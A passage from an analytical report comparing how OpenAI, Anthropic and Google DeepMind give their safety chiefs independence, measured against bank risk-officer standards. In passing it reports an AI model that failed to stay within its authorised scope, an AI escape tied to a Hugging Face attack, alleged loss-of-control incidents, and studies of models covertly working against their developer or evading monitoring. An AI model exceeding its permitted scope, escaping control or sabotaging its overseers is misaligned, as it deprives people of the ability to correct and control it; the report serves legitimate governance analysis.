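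The framework hardly mentions the head of safety. The group oversees the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader", but that leader has no separate vote, veto or right to a hearing. The 2025 framework does not list the group's members, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes them as internal safety leaders, so Jain may well be one. If she is, she can reach Altman without going through Glaese.

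OpenAI requires staff to document the reports that reach the group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so a chief executive who overruled the group would risk colleagues finding out. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but the framework does not require it to tell the public that leadership rejected a recommendation.

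#### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included Altman, Mądry and Lilian Weng, who led safety before Heidecke. That September, OpenAI made it a committee of non-executive directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The change removed the chief executive from the body that reviews his decisions, but it also removed the people who led safety work.

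Under the framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the restructuring on certain conditions. In the restructuring, the committee, which remains part of the Foundation's board, also gained the power to require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.

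This is a real veto, and it belongs to directors who do not run the company. Whether they use it depends on what they are told. The framework promises the committee "visibility into processes", but it does not require anyone to send the committee each recommendation from the advisory group or to report that Altman has rejected one. The OCC's standards do call for such a report when a bank's risk function and its chief executive disagree significantly. Jain could presumably write to Kolter, but she would be bypassing Glaese and Altman without a rule to support her. The published conditions cover models and safety practices but do not give the committee a vote on who leads the safety staff.

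#### A framework overdue for revision

OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it does not seem to have done so. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework. On 1 September it said in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and still linked to the 2025 version as the framework in force.

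Under that version, OpenAI should "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI spoke of slowing Astra's development, continued the work that met its new security requirements and paused the rest. This may be consistent with the framework, since OpenAI was still writing the requirements and had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. But the company was deciding what the safeguards should be while also judging whether they were good enough, and it has not said what part the advisory group or the directors played.

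OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian law and a European code that has its own provisions on dividing risk duties. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach in its announcement. The new document's section on responsibility for risk management names two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, but no executive. The head of safety systems and the head of preparedness are among those who may propose amendments, but the legal department decides which updates are necessary. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish company's board.

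In late September the company was also working on rules for "safety cases", structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The most recent description of the procedure, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

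"May" is weaker than the 2025 text, which makes the advisory group responsible for reviewing every release within the framework's scope. The weaker wording may simply reflect that the new procedure covers many more decisions, including early research decisions that the group never handled. But if OpenAI also uses "may" in the revised framework for releases, the group's review, which was part of the procedure, will become optional.

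### Chen's case for putting safety inside research

Chen told staff that the July reorganisation was a response to OpenAI training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety should be integrated with developing new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

A safety researcher who is involved while a model is still in training can change how OpenAI trains it. By the week before launch, OpenAI has spent the money and customers are waiting, so a safety objection can do little except delay the release. The Basel Committee wants CROs to take part in decisions on strategy and new products for much the same reason.

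TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* summarises the view of unnamed critics that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Glaese is now responsible both for producing models and for judging whether they are safe. If Jain wants six more weeks and a research manager does not, Glaese can settle the dispute before anyone above her knows about it. She may settle it well, and her background in alignment should help. But the OCC's standards try to prevent this kind of dual-hatting in banks by barring the head of any front line unit from overseeing the risk function.

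Chen's argument supports having safety staff work alongside researchers from the start, but it does not explain why they should also report to the head of research. A bank's CRO can join early discussions of a new product and still answer to the chief executive and the risk committee. OpenAI could keep everything Chen wants and also have Jain report to Kolter's committee. Nothing in the published parts of Chen's memo suggests that he considered this.

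The faster pace also weakens his case in one respect, because shorter release cycles leave less time to take a disagreement to someone more senior, so more disputes end with Glaese. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that this was not a very fair description and that the company's practices remained rigorous.

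OpenAI's record gives the critics some grounds for suspicion. Its Superalignment team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it 20 percent of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI later broke up two more teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Some of each team's work probably continued elsewhere in the company, but a safety manager there has good reason to think their own team may not last.

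### When safety findings stopped a release

The best evidence in favor of OpenAI's arrangements is that the company has slowed or paused work on models since Glaese took charge. In August 2026 it slowed Astra. It also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

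The August measures also gave staff the power to stop work. If an automated monitor finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This resembles a hard limit on a trading desk, where staff act first and argue with senior people afterwards. The power covers training, testing and internal use, but not the decision to release a model.

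The clearest case came a month later, when Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back and said it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company gave up the planned launch while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is evidence that a safety team inside research can sometimes stop a product.

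The delay is weaker evidence about independence, because OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The advisory group may have recommended it over objections from the product side, or the directors may have insisted on it, but Altman may equally have wanted it himself. After the Hugging Face attack, another escape could have damaged the share sale and brought in regulators, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to be cautious. The August slowdown is uncertain evidence for the same reason.

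The banking studies have the same selection problem. If a chief executive would have refused the $120 million limit anyway, the refusal is no evidence of the CRO's power to refuse it. The proper test of OpenAI's arrangements will come when the head of safety wants to stop a model that the chief executive wants to release. OpenAI could make the existing evidence more useful by publishing what the advisory group recommended on GPT-6.1 Astra and whether leadership agreed immediately.

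### Robinson's resignation and the October dismissals

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. On 3 October 2026, days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, he published an essay in the Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". His main complaint, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, is that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next without taking the care he believes is necessary. He objected to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear, and wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

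An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this reply. But it does not fully answer Robinson, who was describing ordinary launches, because a company can stop one alarming model and still rush the others.

Robinson also thought new rules and laws would not be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If he is right, moving Jain closer to the board would not fix the problem he saw. Pernell and her colleagues reached a related conclusion about banks, where some CROs shared the traders' appetite for risk. But culture depends partly on what happens to people who object, and a head of safety whose job is secure can protect more junior staff who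 speak up.

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. He said he received nothing in writing, only a spoken explanation about how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as believing he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

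OpenAI denied this. It first said, in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later cited a further breach of trust without giving details. Outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts, and a company has to be able to dismiss safety staff who actually leak secrets. Dismissing a CRO raises the same difficulty, which the Basel Committee helps to resolve by providing that the bank should discuss its reasons with the supervisor.

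On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the advisory group and another advisory council. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to honour Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. It also mentioned that Balesni had discussed his monitoring work with board members and senior executives. So a safety researcher well below Jain could talk to directors, at least informally. According to the letter, Balesni lost his job even though he believed that senior people supported the work.

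In November OpenAI named four outside evaluators, including METR, for a first round of assessments. California sued the company the same week. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleged an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He also alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If the case reaches discovery, the state could ask for the advisory group's recommendations and leadership's replies.

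## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the Anthropic employee who carries out the company's safety framework. The RSO and the chief executive jointly decide whether the risks of the company's models are acceptable. Few bank chief risk officers have as much formal power, and OpenAI's head of safety has no separate vote on a release. But Anthropic's last known RSO is also its chief science officer and one of its founders, and the framework has no rule on who may remove him.

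### The RSO's duties

Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times, including five times in 2026. Every revision has kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The latest version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

Under that version, the RSO approves decisions to develop or release models, based on the company's risk assessments. The RSO also reviews major contracts, such as model distribution deals, to check that they fit the policy. This review could matter in a disputed launch, because a contract that promises a partner the model by a certain date makes a delay much harder to request.

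The other duties are to propose changes to the policy, oversee how the company implements it, handle reports of breaches, and make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Overseeing implementation includes making sure the work has enough resources, but the policy doesn't give the RSO their own budget or the right to take a budget dispute to the directors.

The RSO's duty to interpret the policy is important because many of the policy's requirements depend on whether one model is "significantly more capable" than another, or whether an argument played a "major role" in a decision. By settling such questions, the RSO can affect how much outside scrutiny decisions receive, including the RSO's own.

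### How a Risk Report becomes a decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. It covers every publicly available model, along with any model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. It describes the threats, test results and safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than 60 pages to the possibility that a model might secretly work against the company. Its argument is based on eight claims, one of which is that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

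Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any training or release plans that depend on it. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

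Sending the directors the internal comments is a useful protection, and OpenAI's framework has no equivalent requirement. If a specialist wrote that the tests were too weak and the chief executive and RSO went ahead anyway, the directors would receive the objection as well as the decision, but only after the decision was made. In the bond-desk example, the risk committee would not learn that the CRO's analysts doubted the $120 million limit until the desk had permission to buy.

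| Decision | Who makes it | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Approve an ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO | Board and trust hear afterwards |
| Approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with other AI systems | Chief executive, RSO, board and trust | Nobody else named |
| Change the policy | Board | Chief executive and RSO propose the change, and the trust advises |
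| Choose outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Board advises |
| Interpret the policy | RSO | Nobody named |
| Appoint or remove the RSO | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Anthropic does not explain what happens when the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, which would give the RSO a veto. An RSO who wanted six more weeks of testing could withhold approval, and the chief executive could not simply overrule them, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. But the policy does not require either of them to take the disagreement to the directors. If the RSO gave way after a private argument, the board and the trust would receive a decision that both had approved.

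Anthropic will also launch many models between Risk Reports. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. The RSO must approve such a release, but the policy requires the steps above, including the notice to the directors, only for Risk Reports.

#### When the board and the trust must approve

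The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks that Anthropic cannot prevent. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Suppose a report covers a model that could help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The specialists put the chance that somebody will use it in a catastrophic attack at 1 percent a year, even with safeguards, and they consider that too high for the benefits. But two competitors sell equally capable models with weaker safeguards, and most attackers would switch to those if Anthropic withdrew its own. The specialists estimate that withdrawing the model would reduce the total danger by only 0.1 percentage points a year, so they recommend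 keeping it on sale. (The figures are invented.)

This report should go to the board and the trust because its recommendation depends on the comparison with competitors. If better safeguards had instead reduced the model's own risk to 0.1 percent, and the specialists thought that was acceptable regardless of what competitors did, the chief executive and the RSO could approve the report themselves.

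The exception applies to a sensible kind of case, because any lab can argue that "someone else will do it anyway" about almost any model, and people who want to launch have a reason to find that convincing. Requiring two more bodies to accept the argument, one of them with no financial stake in the launch, is a stronger check than OpenAI's framework places on its own allowance for competitors.

It is hard to decide when the exception applies. A report could mention competitors in one section, conclude elsewhere that the model's own risk is tolerable, and leave readers to guess which argument mattered more. The policy does not reserve that judgement for the directors, so the RSO would probably make it as a question of interpretation, and would then be deciding whether their own approval is enough. The directors and trustees could object when they received the report, but the model might already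 be on sale.

#### Review by outsiders

The trust has some ways to examine a decision itself. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

Anthropic must get outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research seems to be doubling the pace of progress. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic activated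 part of the policy just before it went public in November. That part may have been the "highly capable" threshold, since the summary also mentions criticism of the race to build self-improving AI, but this is unconfirmed.

Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their reviews therefore usually arrive too late to stop a decision, though they can embarrass the people who made it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised one such assessment in October, in which METR questioned a risk report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

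### Jared Kaplan's two posts

In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan would succeed Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer, as RSO. Both are among the company's seven co-founders and held the post alongside a senior technical job. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor to Kaplan. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) still described him in November 2026 as chief science officer, with responsibilities in research, model evaluation and risk reduction. These responsibilities fit the RSO's work but do not confirm that he still has the title.

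If he does, he is dual-hatted in a way that the Basel Committee's principles would not allow at a large bank. A chief science officer is partly responsible for making models more capable, and the RSO has to decide whether they have become too dangerous. Kaplan also worked with Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, on scaling laws, which predict how models improve as they grow, and he developed Constitutional AI, a method of training models to follow written principles. A Risk Report must include a judgment on whether Anthropic's training produced models that behave as intended, so as RSO he would be judging work that is partly his own, which the Basel Committee warns against.

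Kaplan's technical knowledge is also the best reason to give him the job. An RSO who didn't understand how Anthropic trained a model would have to rely on the people who trained it, which is how JPMorgan Chase's risk committee missed the bank's London losses. Kaplan can probably recognise a weak test without help, and researchers may accept a refusal from him that they would resent from a compliance officer.

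#### What a founder has to lose

Being a founder both weakens and strengthens Kaplan's independence. His financial stake weakens it. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the share sale published in The Standard, gave the company's expected value as $1.5 trillion. If Kaplan owned 1 percent of it (an invented figure), his stake would be worth $15 billion, and a delayed launch that lowered the share price by 2 percent would cost him $300 million, far more than any bonus at the bond desk.

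The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. That would reduce Kaplan's personal loss in the example to $60 million, and his charities would lose the other $240 million. The pledge helps less than it might seem to, because a founder who cares about those charities may dislike losing their money as much as his own, and may feel better about trying to protect it.

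When a CRO gives way, it is usually because they fear for their job, but Kaplan is a founder with billions of dollars and has little reason to fear losing a salary. He has also known Amodei since before they founded the company together. If he resigned over a launch, employees, customers and journalists would want to know why, which makes him hard to dismiss even if no rule protects him.

But this protection does not come with the post. If Anthropic replaced Kaplan with an employee who had ten years' experience and a modest shareholding, the new RSO would have the same formal power to refuse approval but a much stronger incentive not to use it. Long friendship can also weaken independence, because an RSO may be more hesitant to accuse a co-founder of recklessness than a stranger.

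#### Who could remove him

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to keep the post of RSO but does not say who appoints, supervises, pays or removes the officer. Kaplan's main job suggests that he reports to Amodei, who may therefore be able to replace him as RSO.

The promise to maintain the post has some value, because abolishing it would mean changing the policy. The board must approve any such change after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish it. The policy requires none of these steps for replacing the RSO. Kaplan could also hand over the title while staying on as chief science officer, in which case Anthropic might not even have to file a Form 8-K.

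### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic filed a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out what investors were buying and who would control the company, terms Anthropic could amend until it completed the sale. The shares began trading on 19 November, and the sale raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

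The board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard reported from the filing that the committee's members at that point were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell. Anthropic describes Liddell as a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper who was deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term.

Neither man is an Anthropic executive, whereas the Federal Reserve's rules let a bank's chief executive sit on its risk committee. Narasimhan's experience is also relevant, because drug companies have to show that a product is safe enough before they sell it, and they regularly abandon products after spending heavily on them. But neither director has made his career in AI, so they will depend on Anthropic's staff to explain what test results mean. This could matter, since Stulz and colleagues found that more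 expertise on a bank's risk committee was associated with lower risk.

It is unclear whether the RSO reports to this committee. The Standard lists the committee's members but does not describe its charter, and the Responsible Scaling Policy refers only to the board as a whole. The policy predates the prospectus by more than three months, so Anthropic may have since created a reporting line without adding it to the policy. The charter provisions that would make the most difference to the RSO are regular meetings with the committee without other executives, a duty to tell the committee when the RSO and chief executive disagree, and a committee vote on the RSO's removal.

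The committee has only two members, so it can meet at short notice. But if one of them is travelling or has been persuaded by the chief executive, the RSO has one director left to turn to.

### The trust's directors and the founders' votes

The committee's power comes from the board, so it matters who chooses the directors. Anthropic lets the trust choose some directors and shareholders choose the rest, and the founders control most of the shareholders' choices.

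The trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect and remove a majority of the directors. These shares pay no dividends and generally carry no other votes. When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, which means at least four of the seven.

Shareholders elect the other directors. Founder LLC holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes in these elections and on other general shareholder matters. Its first members are all seven founders, including Kaplan. Ordinary investors therefore cannot win a vote against a director unless some of the founders agree with them.

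This benefits an RSO because if Anthropic delays a profitable model and its share price falls, investors cannot replace the directors with people who would release it. Pressure to please shareholders may have been part of the problem at the banks that Aebi and colleagues studied.

The trust protects the RSO less directly. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, it has no stated power to dismiss the chief executive. If Amodei replaced an RSO who had refused to approve a launch, the trustees would have to learn of it, decide that the board had handled it badly, and replace enough directors for the board to reverse the decision or dismiss Amodei. Determined trustees might do this in a few weeks. The trust is more useful as a threat that makes directors attentive than as a way to save a particular RSO's job.

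The trustees' expertise also matters. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Its newest appointee, in October, was the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, Kaplan, as one of the founders, could help overrule the trustees who review his decisions as RSO.

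Under the arrangements in the filing, the founders also have some influence over how the board organizes itself. Because one holder elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require its nominating committee to be fully independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. Nominating committees often recommend who should serve on a board's other committees. If Anthropic's does so, one of Kaplan's co-founders will help choose the directors who oversee safety and risk.

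### How staff report a breach

The policy depends on employees noticing when the company fails to follow it. At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report in full, about 7 percent of a workforce that Palazzolo (2026), in *Anthropic Org Chart*, put at around 3,000 in May. All staff with regular security clearance receive a version with a few redactions. They were entitled to the full report until July 2026, but Anthropic decided some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

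An employee who suspects a breach of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* can report it anonymously or under their own name. Under the 2025 version of the policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The current version requires more than one possible recipient, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. This matters because an RSO who approved a release has an interest in finding that the approval followed the rules.

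Anthropic must promptly investigate reports of breaches, correct any breach it confirms and keep a record of each case. The board receives a quarterly update on these reports, including those the company rejected. If a confirmed breach creates a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board and may also tell the public.

When a complaint concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. For example, an employee might believe that Kaplan approved the biological-weapons report described above without sending it to the board and the trust, even though it relied on the comparison with competitors. The employee could report him to a director. This gives employees who may be several levels below the chief executive a right of access to a director. OpenAI's dismissed researchers had no right as definite when they wrote to its directors.

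However, the policy does not require that director to be independent or specify who investigates. The board includes Dario and Daniela Amodei, so a complaint about one founder could go to another. The separate reporting policy may be stricter on both points. In March, Anthropic (2026) published a new edition of the reporting policy that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option is sensible because most people would rather ask a question than accuse an executive.

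The policy also protects people who report breaches from retaliation and bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were wise.

Anthropic has disclosed only minor breaches of earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 it reported that it had completed one set of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its willingness to admit them is mildly encouraging, but they are little evidence of how it would treat a complaint that threatened a major launch.

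### The company's case and its critics' case

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that promise with narrower ones. If Anthropic develops a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If its competitors can all make such arguments, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. In other circumstances, it can choose whether to pause.

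As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company's main reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If the most careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that such policies can be useful without being ironclad, because governments may adopt widely used precautions as a minimum standard.

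Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues more broadly that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better practices, partly because good researchers consider those practices when choosing an employer. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

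Amodei's strongest recent evidence is Anthropic's decision to start training its next major model in January instead of November, which he announced in late November, days after the shares began trading. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. But Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice and plainly supported it, so it does not show whether an RSO could have imposed one on him.

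Critics doubt that the present arrangements would hold if he did not want a delay. In criticisms that Mowshowitz collected, Nathan Calvin objected that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow or stop on its own when it cannot show that its models are safe. He also objected that a second, weaker framework, which the company wrote alongside the policy for legal purposes, has no binding rules on internal use of models. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The list is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic cares only about money, but Calvin's complaint is narrower, because the policy can leave Anthropic free to make a bad decision even if it has made many good ones.

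Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Experts told the same outlet that the company has wide leeway in how it measures that benefit. If an RSO told the directors that a launch violated the company's mission, they could disagree without obviously breaching any duty.

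Mowshowitz has a similar worry about Risk Reports. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he praises the reports for revealing facts that embarrass the labs, but says a company could probably game one if it wanted to. He adds that Anthropic has not given its embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, the full access it promised. He quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

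The two men agree on that last point. Amodei's promise to stop if safe development seemed impossible is useful only if somebody can persuade him that it is. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei would realise this in time. As RSO, Kaplan may be well placed to tell him, since he understands the models and would be difficult to ignore. But he has worked towards the same goal for as long as Amodei has, and he would have to conclude that the company they founded together should stop its main work.

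## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic have their own boards, while Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI belong to larger companies whose directors also oversee advertising, social networks or rockets. At these three labs, the lab's chief and then the parent's chief executive can overrule the head of safety before any director hears about the disagreement. The head of safety's independence therefore depends on two reporting lines, one from the head of safety to the lab's chief and one from the lab to the parent's board.

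Much about both lines is unpublished. Any of the three companies may have firm internal rules that outsiders have never seen, so the lack of a published rule does not prove that a company has none.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet. Four internal bodies help assess its models or advise on the risks.

| Body | Who leads it | Leader's other post | Stated role | Latest account |
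|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Chief operating officer; vice president, responsibility | Reviews projects against Google's AI Principles and advises teams | March 2026 |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Guards against extreme risks from future systems | March 2026 |
| Launch Review forum | Not named | Not named | Approves model releases | February 2026 |
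| AGI Futures Council | Not named | Not named | Advises Alphabet's board and management | February 2026 |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that could match people at most intellectual work. The first two rows come from Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, and the other two from Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

Ibrahim's two roles would be a problem at a large bank. The Basel Committee says a CRO should not also be chief operating officer. The person who keeps the business running on schedule has a reason to dislike delays. King, her co-chair, is closer to a head of safety, because responsibility is her main job. The page does not explain what happens if King and Ibrahim disagree.

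Legg's position resembles Jared Kaplan's at Anthropic. He understands the models and has a founder's standing, but he also holds a senior scientific post at the lab whose work he judges. His council appears to have less formal power than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind says Legg's council works closely with Ibrahim and King's council to "safeguard" research and systems, but does not mention a vote or veto over releases.

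### Who accepts the risk of a Gemini release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, contains the company's rules for severe risks. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or escape human control. For each risk, it defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. The April version added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some significant but less severe risks.

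If tests show that a new Gemini model has reached the critical level for biological weapons, staff develop safeguards, try to break them, and write a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees that it is.

The framework's one-paragraph governance section does not identify this function. Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but does not list any. The Launch Review forum is the most likely candidate because it approves model releases, but outsiders cannot tell whether King or Legg sits on it, whether product managers outnumber them, or whether the lab's chief can overrule it.

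The unnamed function has a lot of discretion and may consider what other companies' models can already do. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its trust when that comparison plays a major role, but Google DeepMind treats it as one factor among several and does not refer it to anyone more senior. The framework also calls for safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", which the head of product could cite in a dispute.

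For misuse risks, the function has to approve releases outside the company but not internal use or further development. Models that might accelerate AI research or evade oversight also need its approval before "high-risk" internal use, since they could do damage without being released. The lab can skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the function accepts the risk.

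In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk considered the new version an improvement overall, mainly because of its lower capability levels and tighter security. But it called the governance section "thin" and noted that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

Google publishes some of the reasoning behind its decisions. For Gemini 3, its flagship model of late 2025, it released a report on how it had tested the model against the critical levels and why it considered the model safe to release. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside evaluators such as Apollo Research. Outside experts can therefore dispute Google's conclusion, but they cannot find out whether anyone inside the company had already done so.

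### The reorganisation of August and September 2026

The two councils' place in the company became less certain on 5 August, when Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Demis Hassabis would hand over the running of Google DeepMind to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

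Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app, according to Pichai's message to staff, which appears in Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*. The app has more than 950 million monthly users. In a bank, the OCC's standards would bar an executive with these duties from overseeing the risk function. Google has not published whether Legg's council now reports to him. Pichai wrote that the company had to "accelerate" its work and "move fast", and did not mention either safety council.

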